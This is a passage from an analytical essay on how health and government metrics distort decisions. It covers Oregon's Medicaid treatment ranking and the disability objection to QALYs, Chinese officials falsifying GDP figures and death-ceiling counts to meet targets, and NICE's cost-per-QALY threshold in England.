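Medicaid's rules didn't allow Oregon to use the list without a federal waiver. On 3 August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the federal health secretary, refused to approve the plan until Oregon changed it. His department had concluded that the state's ranking depended in substantial part on valuing a disabled person's life less than other people's, contrary to the new Americans with Disabilities Act.

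The department's lawyers objected most strongly to the telephone survey, which they said "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". They cited Hadorn and others as evidence that people without a disability tend to underrate the lives of those who have it. The commission had found the same pattern in its survey. Oregon replied that the survey had little effect on the ranking, but its own analysis showed that replacing every survey score with 0.5 would move more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places, and one by 161.

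The lawyers also objected to decisions that had nothing to do with the survey. Oregon would pay for a liver transplant for cirrhosis unless alcohol had caused the disease. The lawyers saw no medical reason in the record for the distinction and considered alcoholism a disability. The formula had placed transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis on line 263, well within the covered part of the list, but the commissioners moved them to line 690, outside it, during the line-by-line review. Participants at the community meetings had thought that people whose illness came from their way of life should have lower priority.

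Barbara Roberts, Oregon's governor, protested that the plan would not apply to disabled people until 1993. Sullivan answered that the delay applied only to people who received a particular federal disability benefit, and that the plan would cover other disabled people immediately.

### The disability objection

The objection begins with the premise that a quality-adjusted measure, by definition, scores a year with a serious disability lower than a year in full health. Oregon deducted 0.373 for using a wheelchair under one's own control, leaving 0.627. Ten more years of life for a wheelchair user therefore count as 6.27 QALYs, compared with 10 for someone in perfect health.

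The evidence supports the claim that these low scores come from people who don't know what the disability is like. San Diego's much smaller deduction suggests that Oregon's figure also resulted partly from the questionnaire itself. One remedy is to ask wheelchair users, but they would probably give higher scores, which would make treatments that help people walk again appear less valuable.

| Score for a year in a wheelchair | Yearly gain from saving someone who will use a wheelchair | Yearly gain from enabling a wheelchair user to walk |
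|---|---|---|
| 0.627 (Oregon) | 0.627 | 0.373 |
| 0.94 (San Diego) | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 (no difference) | 1 | 0 |

The two gains always add up to 1, so any change in the score that helps one group of patients harms the other. This is why Robert Kaplan, who had developed the San Diego scale, was angry about the federal decision. Baker explains that if officials may not count improvements in quality of life, they undervalue treatments that improve a disabled person's life without saving it or fully curing the person.

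Oregon's scores mostly had an indirect effect on who got treated, which is another problem with the objection. The commission ranked treatments by their effect on an average patient, so a wheelchair user with appendicitis had the same claim to surgery as anyone else. The scores could still harm disabled people when the illness itself was disabling or when a treatment would save a life but leave the patient disabled. The 1991 categories had a similar effect because they ranked treatments that prevented death and led to full recovery above those that prevented death without full recovery.

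The last premise is the moral claim that it's wrong to give people less chance of staying alive because they are disabled, even if this produces more health overall. A person who can't walk may want to live just as much as anyone else, and has as much to lose by dying. Being unable to cure the disability as well seems a poor reason to give the person's life a lower priority. Supporters of QALYs can reply that everyone's improvements count equally and that any limited budget leaves somebody without treatment, but this doesn't address the objection.

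One possible compromise is to count every extra year of life as 1 and to use quality scores only for improvements in health. This protects disabled people from being ranked lower for life-saving treatment, and it still counts enabling someone to walk as a benefit. However, the total would no longer measure health consistently. Saving a person who will need a wheelchair and then enabling them to walk would count for 1.373 a year, while a single treatment that did both would count for only 1. That inconsistency is a smaller fault than treating disabled people's survival as less important.

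### Approval and a second formula

The commission removed the survey data and revised the list again. DiPrete and Coffman recall that federal lawyers would accept only two factors, whether a treatment prevented death and what it cost. The 1992 letter was less strict, since it allowed any neutral factor that did not take disability into account. The commissioners now had fewer measurements and relied even more on their own judgement. The new Clinton administration granted the waiver on 19 March 1993, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*.

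By 2007 the programme had covered more than 1.5 million people at one time or another, out of the 5 to 6 million who had lived in Oregon over the whole period. DiPrete and Coffman credit the list with making this expansion possible, but the list itself produced only modest savings. The state's actuary estimated that the covered treatments cost about 90% as much as the entire list, because much of the expensive care ranked high. Oregon also paid for diagnostic tests, whatever the condition turned out to be. The federal government was reluctant to let the state cut treatments when revenue fell, so Oregon sometimes had to restrict eligibility or payments to providers after all.

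In 2006 the commission returned to a formula, although it no longer used the telephone survey or put cost at the centre. It divided treatments into nine categories and gave each a weight, from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for inconsequential care. The commissioners scored each condition for its effects on healthy life, suffering, other people and vulnerable groups, with an extra score in some categories for preventing complications. They then calculated:

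total = category weight × sum of the impact scores × effectiveness × need for treatment

For example, a treatment for a chronic disease might have a category weight of 75, impact scores that add up to 10, an effectiveness of 4 out of 5, and a need of 1, because every patient requires it. Its total is 3,000. A treatment for an illness that goes away by itself has a category weight of 5, so with the same other scores it would get only 200. Cost is used only to break ties.

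The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* reports that the commission had to adjust fewer than 5% of lines by hand under this system, compared with more than 70% under the old one. The new formula probably needed few corrections because the commissioners' judgement was built into it. They chose the category weights after years of deciding which treatments mattered most, and they expected the set of uncovered treatments to stay almost the same. The low correction rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the order was right. The formula did make the commissioners' priorities easier to see, since anyone could ask why chronic disease had a weight of 75 and not 50.

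### The end of the waiver

Oregon's legislature banned the use of QALYs in ranking treatments in 2024, through Senate Bill 1508. Terdal, a health consumer advocate, sent legislators the 1992 federal letter as evidence. Oregon had stopped using its original survey scores more than thirty years earlier, but the 2006 formula still included a score for "healthy life years", and many published studies that a commission might consult use QALYs. The disability objection applies less to the 2006 score than to QALYs, because the score measures how much harm an untreated condition does, so more disabling conditions get higher priority.

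The list had already lost much of its power to limit spending. Since 2012, federal officials have not allowed Oregon to cover fewer treatments by moving the funding line up the list. The line has stayed where it was, so legislators can no longer respond to a budget shortfall as the 1989 law was meant to allow.

The waiver for the list ends on 1 January 2027. After that, Oregon can no longer refuse a treatment just because it falls below the line. Medicaid's ordinary rules forbid states from denying a required service solely because of a patient's diagnosis, but they allow limits based on medical necessity. Oregon may still use the research behind the list to help judge whether a treatment is necessary and likely to work for a particular patient.

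Heatherington's 2026 testimony to the legislature, *History of the Prioritized List*, defended the list's original purpose, which was to stop the state from dropping groups of people whenever its budget was tight. Oregon will still face that problem after the waiver ends. If it needs to save money on Medicaid, it will have to rely more on the measures the 1989 law tried to avoid, such as paying doctors less and tightening the rules on who qualifies.

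## Growth targets and death ceilings for Chinese officials

A Chinese mayor's next job could depend on how fast the local economy grew, and the mayor's own statistics bureau compiled the growth figures. Oregon's commissioners had nothing to gain personally from how they ranked treatments.

The Communist Party fills local posts from above, so Beijing picks provincial leaders, who pick mayors. After market reforms began in 1978, Beijing gave local leaders more control over their economies and judged them by the results. In *Mayors’ Promotion Incentives and Subnational-level GDP Manipulation in China*, Zeng and Zhou (2023) describe 1993 rules that required assessors to rate officials on integrity, competence, diligence and achievements. Achievements made up more than 60% of the rating, and assessors generally measured them by growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an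 economy produces.

GDP measures output, not welfare. It includes a steel mill's production without subtracting the harm from its smoke, and it counts the cost of building an airport that nobody uses. Party leaders used it as a proxy for welfare, which was reasonable in a poor country where more output usually meant more jobs and food. Officials' careers also depended on loyalty and personal connections, and economists still disagree about how much growth mattered.

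### How 8% became 12%

Each March the central government announces a national growth target. Provinces, cities and counties announce their own, which are not legally binding. In *Taming Cycles*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) compared these targets over two decades. Before 2010 the average provincial target was about two percentage points above the national one, and the average city target was two points above that, so when the national target was 8%, the average city target was about 12%.

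Suppose Beijing wants 6% growth. A province that announces a target of 7% looks ambitious, and it still meets Beijing's target if its cities manage only 6.5%. The cities reason the same way and announce 8%. Indian states raised their sterilisation quotas for similar reasons in 1976.

Local governments also raised their targets quickly in good years and lowered them slowly in bad ones. This did little harm in the early 2000s, when national growth usually beat the target by more than two percentage points. After 2010 the economy slowed and targets didn't fall fast enough, so many cities struggled to meet them. National growth then stayed within about half a percentage point of its target almost every year until 2019, which is unusually steady.

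### Does growth win promotion?

The best-known evidence that economic growth helps Chinese officials win promotion comes from Li and Zhou's *Political turnover and economic performance* (2005). They followed top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that those whose economies did better were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their jobs. *Growth at the Margin* (Kefan Chen, 2025) studied the careers of more than 1,600 city Party secretaries, whose guidance mayors must follow. It found that each extra percentage point of growth above the city's target raised the chance of promotion by 9% to 10%, and that secretaries who met their targets were promoted about a year and a half sooner.

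Wiebe (2021), in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, collected data on the leaders of prefectures, the level of government that includes most large cities, and found no correlation between growth and promotion. When he re-ran the analyses in five earlier papers, their results for these leaders did not hold up under other reasonable choices of method, though he did find some evidence of a link for county leaders. Even where growth and promotion are correlated, patronage may partly explain it, because a well-connected official might be given a booming city to run and later a promotion.

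Some research suggests that superiors rewarded reports of success whether or not they were true. According to *The Limits of Meritocracy*, mayors who reported better enforcement of the one-child policy were more likely to be promoted, but a measure of enforcement that mayors hadn't manipulated did not predict promotion. Zeng and Zhou found that mayors who reported faster economic growth were also more likely to be promoted, regardless of how fast their cities grew as measured by night-time light. If this is right, the promotion system partly selected officials who were good at exaggerating.

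### Catching false growth

County, city and provincial statistics bureaus each calculate GDP for their own area and answer to that area's government. In 2012 the national bureau began collecting data directly from larger firms, but fabrication continued. Henglan, in Guangdong province, reported industrial output of 8.51 billion yuan that year, of which national auditors could find only 2.22 billion.

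Arithmetic shows that something was wrong with the local growth figures. Cities and provinces cover much the same economy as the nation, so their average growth, weighted by size, should be close to national growth. In *Career Incentives and GDP Falsification*, Ni and Jiang (2024) found that annual growth from 1999 to 2016 averaged 9.33% in the national figures, 11.06% in the provincial figures and 11.73% in the city figures. Over ten years, output would multiply by 2.4 at the national rate and by 3.0 at the city rate.

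Economists have looked for exaggerated growth figures using satellite measurements of city lights at night, which officials can't alter. Cities generally get brighter as they get richer, so Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Career Incentives, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation*, used changes in light to predict each city's growth and compared the prediction with the official figure. The gap widened during a leader's first term and peaked in its last year. It was also larger when rival leaders reported faster growth, especially those in cities with similar economies.

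Exaggerating growth improved a leader's chances of promotion, but Xu and colleagues also found reasons for restraint. Reporting a high figure one year raises superiors' expectations for the next. New leaders can also admit poor growth more safely, because they can blame their predecessors.

Estimating growth from night lights depends on how well light predicts growth, so Zeng and Zhou used an age limit instead. Mayors could be promoted to the next rank at 57 but not at 58. Turning 58 therefore changes a mayor's motives, but it should not suddenly change the city's economy. Between 2003 and 2013, reported growth was 3.4 percentage points higher under mayors who were still young enough for promotion, while night lights, electricity use, the number of new firms and productivity showed almost no difference.

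Zeng and Zhou tested whether night lights were too crude to register a few points of growth. They checked the lights against two known economic shocks, one of them the 2008 financial crisis, and concluded that a change of 1.5 points would have shown up. They also found no jump in government spending at the age limit, so there was no clear sign that eligible mayors were building things that would only light up later. After 2013, when new Party guidelines gave less weight to GDP and more to debt and the environment, the difference at the age limit disappeared. This is good evidence that the mayors' ambitions had caused it.

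Growth figures cluster at or just above the targets. Ni and Jiang cite a 2018 study in which cities just met or beat their targets about five times as often as they just missed them, and provinces about four times as often. Chen found a smaller excess, with results just above the target 1.5 to 2 times as common as he would have expected without the incentive. This bunching shows that officials cared about meeting the targets, but cities could have met them either by inventing output or by producing more.

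In 2017 and 2018 several local governments admitted that they had overstated their economic figures. The governor of Liaoning, in the north-east, said the province had inflated its GDP and government revenue by at least 20% between 2011 and 2014. Caixin Global's *Fudged Numbers Revealed as Officials' Performance Redefined* reported that Inner Mongolia had overstated its industrial output for 2016 by 290 billion yuan, or 40% of the original figure. Binhai, a development zone in Tianjin, cut its reported 2016 GDP by a third, partly because it stopped counting what locally registered companies produced elsewhere. Party inspectors were pressing local officials, who also expected a coming economic census to expose the false figures.

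False provincial figures don't prove that China's national growth figures were false, because the national bureau calculates GDP separately instead of adding up the provinces' reports. Ni and Jiang review studies that disagree widely about the national figures. One, based on tax receipts, estimated that growth from 2010 to 2016 was 1.8 percentage points a year below the official rate. Another, based on night lights, found that growth from 2003 to 2012 was faster than reported. A third found that the official figures smoothed out booms and slumps but didn't systematically overstate growth.

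During the Great Leap Forward, from 1958 to 1961, ambitious officials exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain based on those reports, and millions of people starved. The later exaggerations of output were far less dangerous, mainly because the state no longer fed the country by quota.

### Real output and real debt

Much of the extra output that officials reported to reach their targets was real. Chen linked the city targets to factory records with more than 300,000 entries a year. Factories in cities that had just met their targets had higher sales, more output and larger stocks of unsold goods than those in cities that had just missed. They also used more energy and released more pollution, which would be hard to explain if the extra production existed only on paper. Chen estimates that over 80% of the difference between the two groups was real activity.

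This finding seems to conflict with Zeng and Zhou's, that there was almost no real growth behind the mayors' figures, but both may be right because the studies made different comparisons. Zeng and Zhou compared mayors who could still be promoted with mayors who couldn't, while Chen compared cities on either side of a target. A 58-year-old mayor with no chance of promotion still had a target to meet and superiors to answer to, so both kinds of mayor may have pushed factories to produce more, and only the younger ones had a strong reason to lie as well. Chen also studied manufacturers, which local governments can influence more easily than shops or farms.

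Construction is the other way to raise output quickly. Chinese cities keep projects ready to start in the middle of the year, and accounting rules let them record part of a project's value while it is being built. A hypothetical city with an output of 100 billion yuan and a growth target of 8% would fall 1 billion yuan short if its ordinary economy grew by only 7%. It could borrow to build roads that close the gap but bring no later benefit.

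| Year | Output needed | Ordinary economy | Roads built on credit | Total borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108.0bn | 107.0bn | 1.0bn | 1.0bn |
| 2 | 116.6bn | 114.5bn | 2.1bn | 3.2bn |
| 3 | 126.0bn | 122.5bn | 3.5bn | 6.6bn |

The target is never more than a percentage point too high, but the city has to build more than three times as much in the third year as in the first. GDP counts only what a city produces during the year, so last year's road adds nothing to this year's output unless people use it, and the city must build as much again before its GDP can grow at all. The debt keeps accumulating and isn't counted in GDP.

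Chang and colleagues measured how cities actually responded. They subtracted each city's target from its reported growth, and found that after 2010 a city that fell one point short took on extra debt worth 0.76% of its GDP. Much of this went through companies that local governments had set up to borrow for them. Cities also sold a little more land, and provinces that fell a point short increased their infrastructure spending by 0.4% of GDP. SCCEI's *How China’s GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, a summary by a Stanford research centre, adds that the average city fell short by 18.4 points in total between 2011 and 2019. The debt that came from overoptimistic targets was therefore:

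18.4 × 0.76% of GDP ≈ 14% of GDP

Chang and colleagues compared cities with the same actual growth, so the result doesn't just reflect weak economies borrowing more. But an ambitious leader might both set a high target and borrow heavily, in which case a lower target would have prevented less of the debt than the estimate suggests. The estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out cities that borrowed and then hit their targets. The 14% is best taken as a rough measure of a large effect.

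Meanwhile, GDP became a worse guide to the rest of the economy. From 2002 to 2008, an extra percentage point of GDP growth in a province went with 0.9 points more growth in retail sales and 1.8 points more in the revenue of its listed companies. From 2011 to 2019, it went with only 0.06 points more growth in retail sales, and the link with company revenue had disappeared. GDP growth in cities had also stopped tracking productivity. This is close to the original sense of Goodhart's law, because the relationship could break down even where nobody falsified a figure.

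### The death ceilings

In 2004, after a run of well-publicised accidents, the central government gave provinces limits on accidental deaths. This target was much closer to welfare than GDP, because a real fall in accidental deaths is always an improvement, whereas a road that nobody uses raises GDP without helping anyone. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, examined how well the limits worked.

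The State Council, China's cabinet, ordered the change that January and wanted deaths to fall by 2.5% in the first year. The national work-safety agency gave each province a yearly "death ceiling" for industries such as coal mining, farming and railways. There were also ceilings for fires, road accidents, accidents that killed three or more people, and total accidental deaths. Provinces reported their death counts every quarter, and the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, printed them beside the ceilings.

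Exceeding a death ceiling could hold back a provincial official's career. Each province divided its ceilings among its cities, and some adopted a rule known as "no safety, no promotion", which barred local officials from promotion if deaths exceeded their city's share. Guangdong adopted the rule first, in 2005, and by June 2015 it was in force in 20 of the 31 provinces.

Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, but the starting figures were already suspicious. China reported 98,738 road deaths in 2005, about half as many per person as the United States. Its reported workplace death rate was almost identical to the American rate, although China was far poorer and had more dangerous industries.

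Fisman and Wang found that the number of provinces dropped sharply just above 100% of the annual death ceiling, in every category. Accidents depend partly on luck, so about as many provinces should have finished the year at 101% of the ceiling as at 99%. At the end of September there was generally no such drop, except in coal mining, where many provinces had already come close to their limit for the year.

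Officials could get below the ceiling by reclassifying deaths. A person who died within seven days of a crash was counted as a road death, but one who died on the eighth day was counted as a natural death. Towards the end of the year, officials therefore had a reason to keep badly injured people alive for a week, whatever their chances of recovery. Other officials left out deaths at unlicensed firms until 2007, when the safety agency said in a note with no legal force that these deaths counted.

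Either false reporting or real safety measures could produce a break at the ceiling. For example, a province near its limit in November could save lives by closing its most dangerous mines until January. The break was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed several people, where deaths are hardest to hide. This suggests false reporting but doesn't prove it, because these deaths are also hard to prevent at short notice.

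There is also some evidence that safety really improved. The "no safety, no promotion" rule was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of exceeding a ceiling, from an average of 19%. To fake the whole decline, officials would have had to hide more deaths every year, reaching nearly half of those they would once have reported by 2012. That is possible for road deaths, almost 80% of the total, but harder to believe for large mining disasters.

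Neither sign is strong. The estimate for the promotion rule is imprecise, and the rule may have worked by giving city and provincial officials a shared interest in hiding deaths. Among provinces that stayed below their ceilings, those with the rule did no better than those without it. For industrial accidents, which have earlier data, large yearly declines were no more common after 2004 than before. The main change was that provinces stopped reporting increases. Fisman and Wang conclude that officials very probably manipulated the figures, and that the figures cannot show how many lives the programme saved.

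Officials also had little reason to do much better than the ceiling. The safety agency based each year's limit mainly on the previous year's deaths, so a province that reported 10% fewer deaths could expect a ceiling 5% or 6% lower the next year. Growth targets also became harder to meet after a good year. The ceilings covered only accidents, so miners who died slowly from dust in their lungs didn't count towards them.

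### Migrants and people who breathed the smoke

Every Chinese citizen has a registered home district, and people who move for work often can't transfer their registration. The number living away from their registered district grew from a few million when the reforms began to more than 200 million by 2010. For most of that time, officials calculated a place's GDP per head by dividing the output of everyone who worked there by the number of people registered there.

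An imaginary coastal city has 2 million registered residents and 8 million migrants, and each person produces 50,000 yuan a year. The city's output is 500 billion yuan, or 250,000 per registered resident, which is the official figure. If another 8 million migrants arrive and produce the same amount each, the official figure rises to 450,000, although nobody has become richer. The provinces the migrants left look poorer than they are because their absent workers are still counted in their populations. The gap between rich and poor regions therefore looks wider than it is.

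Migrants' work raised the growth on which a mayor's career depended, and leaving them out of the population count made the city look richer per person. But their household registration often kept their children out of the city's schools, and a mayor who paid for more places would have gained little in the assessment.

Chen's results imply that some people who lived near factories breathed dirtier air because their city was close to its growth target, and GDP recorded only the extra production. Counting pollution as well has not fully solved this problem. Zeng and Zhou cite a study that compared satellite readings with official sulphur dioxide data and found false reporting in the regions with the strictest limits.

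### The case for the growth score

China's economic growth rose from about 4% a year before the 1978 reforms to more than 9% after them. By the World Bank's count, nearly 800 million people escaped extreme poverty in the following four decades. No other regime in these eight cases had gains on that scale. Supporters of the promotion contest argue that it gave local leaders a reason to attract investors, build roads and leave private business alone, when they might otherwise have lived off bribes.

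The timing gives this argument some support, because before 2008 output rose with household spending, company revenue and productivity, which made it a fairly good proxy for prosperity. An authoritarian government also has few ways to find out which officials are competent, since it can't rely on elections or a free press. Judging officials by even a distorted growth figure may be better than choosing whoever has the best connections.

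But growth also came from opening markets, moving workers off farms and joining world trade, which would probably have raised incomes under almost any promotion system. If Wiebe is right that growth didn't help prefecture leaders rise, competition for promotion can't explain much of what they achieved. The evidence fits a more modest defence, that the growth score did some good while the country was poor and its targets were easy to beat. This defence doesn't cover the years after 2010, when cities were borrowing to reach growth figures that had become a poor measure of how their residents were doing.

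### Assessment in 2025 and 2026

Beijing has been trying to reduce the role of GDP in assessing officials for over a decade. In 2018 Hainan province dropped growth from the assessment of its 12 regions and judged each by local priorities such as poverty and the environment. Nationally, China Policy's *practising a correct view of political performance* describes criteria that have gradually widened since 2012. But the central government still sets a growth target, which was about 5% in 2025 and is 4.5% to 5% for 2026 (KPMG, 2026).

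In February 2026 the Party began a five-month campaign to teach officials a "correct" view of performance, which put people's welfare and long-term stability ahead of rapid expansion. Frank Chen (2026), in *China's pivot from GDP obsession sparks cadre confusion, testing local governance*, reported that local officials were unsure what to do because Beijing hadn't explained how it would now assess growth. In August, with the campaign largely over, Xi Jinping called for assessments that differ from place to place, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses consolidating, expanding campaign on correct view of governance performance* (2026). The growth target still matters, though. China Daily's *Ensuring transition from old to new growth drivers* (2026) reported that growth of 4.6% in the first three quarters was in line with the target.

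In its plan for the years to 2030, the national statistics bureau promises more indicators of people's living standards and stricter action against fraud. Wang (2026), in *Plan for Statistical Reform and Development Released* (in Chinese), reports that the bureau will also keep the unified system for calculating regional GDP, which took much of that work away from local governments. This system should make GDP harder to fake, but officials can still manipulate many other figures.

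In June, investigators revealed that the city of Nanning had inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan. *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?* (Wei, 2026) describes how the city charged three state-owned companies for land it had already given them, recorded the payments as income and then returned the money as compensation. It did this with one plot as many as 18 times. The next month, a *People's Daily* comment on false corrections of false figures (Zhang, 2026, in Chinese) reported that a district in Fujian had misstated its industrial output by 28% even after an order to stop. Zhang blamed both officials' ambitions and rigid assessments that overemphasised size and growth.

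Officials have already gamed the wider criteria too. The city of Cangzhou, near Beijing, set its counties steep targets for outside investment and online sales, and scored the results without checking them. Xinhua's *Notice of Three Typical Cases of Formalism* (2026, in Chinese) describes how one county told local firms to take on shareholders with tiny stakes from other provinces just before the assessment, so that it could claim 17 new outside investments. One investor put in 1,000 yuan for a 0.02% stake. Another county invented payment records for its online retailers. Inspectors checked five of the larger firms and found that four had reported false sales.

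## The price limit for a year of healthy life in England

Oregon gave up ranking treatments by cost per QALY after one list, but England has used the measure to judge new medicines for more than twenty years. The government set up the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) in 1999, partly because patients' access to a drug depended on where they lived. NICE advises the tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) on which medicines are worth their price, and it normally recommends a medicine only if each extra QALY costs less than a set limit. That limit was £20,000 to £30,000 from 2004 until April 2026.

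The law requires the NHS in England to fund a treatment that NICE recommends, normally within three months, as the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) explains. But NICE mostly appraises new medicines. Nobody holds maternity wards or family doctors to the same limit, and ministers set the NHS's overall budget.

### From a questionnaire to a price

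Patients in drug trials usually fill in a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D. It asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five answers to each question, from no problems to extreme ones, which gives 3,125 combinations of answers.

Members of the public decide how bad each combination is. In a typical interview, a person imagines living ten years in a state of ill health and says how many years in full health would be equally good. If the answer is seven, the state scores 0.7. Economists interview thousands of people about a small selection of states and use the answers to estimate scores for the rest.

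An invented drug for a fatal lung disease shows how NICE uses the scores. For simplicity, the example leaves out discounting.

| | Years of life | Quality score | QALYs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current care | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | £8,000 |
| New drug | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | £40,000 |
| Difference | | | 1.0 | £32,000 |

cost per QALY = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs = £32,000 ÷ 1.0 = £32,000

This is just above the old limit. The company could get under it with a £2,000 discount, and companies often offer NICE such discounts confidentially. The result also depends on a forecast of survival, because trials rarely follow patients until they die. If the drug costs the same but extends life by six months instead of a year, it adds only 0.7 QALYs, at about £46,000 each.

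An independent committee then makes the recommendation, after hearing from patients, carers and doctors. Under the old range, NICE required committees to consider explicitly whether they could still recommend a drug that cost more than £20,000 per QALY, given the uncertainty in the evidence and any benefits the calculation left out. For drugs above £30,000, they needed an increasingly strong case, according to *Opportunity costs and local health service spending decisions*.

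NICE adopted a new set of public scores in 2026. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns on behalf of the drug industry that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve patients' lives without extending them. This would happen if the new scores for ill health are less harsh. Oregon's wheelchair scores involved the same trade-off, so the disability objection to QALYs applies in England too.

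### The health lost elsewhere

NICE needs a limit because the NHS has a fixed budget. If a new drug costs more than the treatment it replaces, the extra money has to come from other patients' care. Suppose other NHS services produce one QALY for every £15,000. The £32,000 for the invented drug would have bought 2.1 QALYs elsewhere, so the NHS gives up about two years of healthy life to gain one. To avoid such losses, NICE should set the limit at what the NHS pays for a QALY at the margin, meaning the cost per QALY of the care it would cut or fail to expand.

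NICE did not derive its original range this way. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, the range reflected the committees' past decisions and seemed a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access.

Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015) tried to measure the true figure in *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*. In 2008 the NHS in England spent most of its money through 152 local bodies. The researchers compared these bodies' spending on 23 categories of illness with the number of deaths. Sicker areas receive more money, so a simple comparison could make spending look harmful. The researchers therefore relied on differences in spending that they could predict from an area's social and economic make-up. They assumed that, after adjusting for need, these characteristics were linked to deaths only through spending.

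The researchers could estimate how spending affected deaths in only 11 of the 23 categories. To convert these effects into QALYs, they assumed that spending reduces the burden of living with a disease by the same proportion as it reduces the years of life lost to it. They then applied the average effect to the other 12 categories. Their best estimate was £12,936 per QALY, with an 89% chance that the true figure was below £20,000.

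The researchers applied their estimate to ranibizumab, a drug for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Without the discount its manufacturer later agreed, the drug would have cost the NHS up to £80 million a year. Spending that much would probably have displaced 6,184 QALYs and caused 411 deaths, mostly among people with cancer or heart, lung or digestive disease.

Zamora and Towse (2023), in *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England*, object that the 89% covers only statistical error in the estimated effects on deaths, not doubt about the assumptions used to convert deaths into QALYs. They found several plausible sets of assumptions that would put the cost per QALY between £20,000 and £30,000. One adjustment also made a large difference to the estimate. The estimated changes in spending across the 23 categories didn't add up to the whole change in the budget, so Claxton and colleagues scaled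 them up. Without this step, their estimate would have been £18,317.

Towse's employer, the Office of Health Economics, receives money from the drug industry. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that £12,936 is too low. Claxton and colleagues thought their figure was more likely too high, partly because they couldn't count illnesses that spending prevents. They also found that areas under financial pressure lose more health when money is short. Later studies by some of the same researchers produced estimates from £5,000 to £15,000. The evidence for any particular number is weak, but the evidence for the old £30,000 limit was even weaker. The health department uses £15,000 when it assesses the effects of its own policies.

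In *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, a defence of new medicines written for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), Jordan contrasts the £70,000 at which the Treasury values a QALY with the department's figure of £15,000. The Treasury's figure is what a year of healthy life is worth to society, while the department's is what it costs the NHS to produce one. If both are right, the government has a good reason to give the NHS more money, but the figures don't justify spending the existing budget on drugs that produce less health than other care would.

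### Twenty years of new medicines

In *Population-health impact of new drugs* (2024), Naci, Murphy and colleagues used the £15,000 figure to estimate whether NICE's recommendations had made the population healthier. They examined 183 drugs that NICE recommended in 339 appraisals between 2000 and 2020. They took each drug's extra cost and extra QALYs per patient from NICE's documents, and used sales figures and the usual length of treatment to estimate how many patients had received it.

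About 19.8 million patients gained 3.75 million QALYs from the drugs, at an extra cost of £75.1 billion. The same money would have produced 5 million QALYs if spent on other NHS care at £15,000 per QALY, so the net loss was 1.25 million. Cancer drugs accounted for a loss of 0.87 million, while drugs for infections and eye diseases did more good than the care they displaced. The typical drug's extra cost would have had to be 42% lower for the drugs to do no harm overall.

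The drugs cost an average of about £20,000 for each QALY they produced (£75.1 billion divided by 3.75 million). They therefore did net harm only if other care produces a QALY for less than that. The table shows the study's main result recalculated at four possible costs per QALY for other care.

| Cost of a QALY from other care | QALYs displaced | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| £12,936 | 5.81m | −2.06m |
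| £15,000 | 5.00m | −1.25m |
| £20,000 | 3.76m | about 0 |
| £30,000 | 2.50m | +1.25m |

Jordan argues that £15,000 is out of date and would be £19,085 in late-2024 prices. Using that figure would remove most of the loss, but the NHS bought these drugs between 2000 and 2020, when prices were lower. She also objects that the study leaves out the rebates companies pay to the government, which came to £6.5 billion between 2019 and 2023. Naci and colleagues reply that rebates were fairly low during most of the period they studied.

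Jordan also objects that the NHS doesn't usually stop providing a service to pay for a drug. Naci told Euronews (2024) that his team had estimated the total loss without linking it to specific care. But a hospital loses something when it can't hire another nurse, even if it closes no wards, and its patients may wait longer.

Drugs become much cheaper once other companies can copy them, but only 35 of the 183 had cheaper copies by 2020. The study probably undercounts the benefits because it can't include patients who will gain health at little cost by taking copies after that year. However, Naci and colleagues note that most cancer drugs have no evidence of longer survival when NICE assesses them, so the figure of 3.75 million QALYs may be too high.

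### Exceptions for patients with names

The patients who gain from a new drug can describe their illness on television, and charities and manufacturers campaign with them. Nobody knows which patients lose, not even the patients themselves. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at population health displacement versus benefits*, the economist Daniel Howdon said that these people are just as real even though nobody can identify them. The rule of rescue had the same weakness in Oregon.

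It helps explain why exceptions to the limit have nearly always allowed the NHS to pay more.

| Exception | Effect |
|---|---|
| End of life, 2009 to 2022 | Up to about £50,000 per QALY for drugs that extended the lives of people expected to die within two years |
| Cancer Drugs Fund, from 2011 | Separate money for cancer drugs that NICE had not recommended, £1.3 billion by 2016 |
| Severity, since 2022 | Each QALY counts as 1.2 or 1.7 for the most severe illnesses |
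| Very rare diseases | £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY |
| Some cures | Prices about 10% higher on average |

NICE says it can accept higher prices where a disease involves large health inequalities, as it did for a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. Its committees have also given weight to novelty. *Innovation as a value in healthcare priority-setting* found that novelty played a meaningful part in 151 of 320 drug appraisals published between 2000 and 2018.

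In making these exceptions, NICE and ministers openly decided that some health gains were worth more than others. The exceptions are mostly not gaming, because they don't disguise how much health a drug produces. Many people think the value of a QALY depends on who receives it, and a public health service can reasonably take this into account. However, Naci and colleagues cite surveys and interviews that found no public support for giving priority to the groups these rules favour.

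The exceptions are also one-sided. When a committee multiplies a severely ill patient's gain by 1.7, it doesn't apply that weight to severely ill patients who lose care elsewhere. Claxton and colleagues argue that any such weight should apply to both. Otherwise a committee following a severity rule can move money from one group of dying patients to another and record this as an improvement. The exceptions are best seen as democratic corrections, but the people who made them had heard from only one side.

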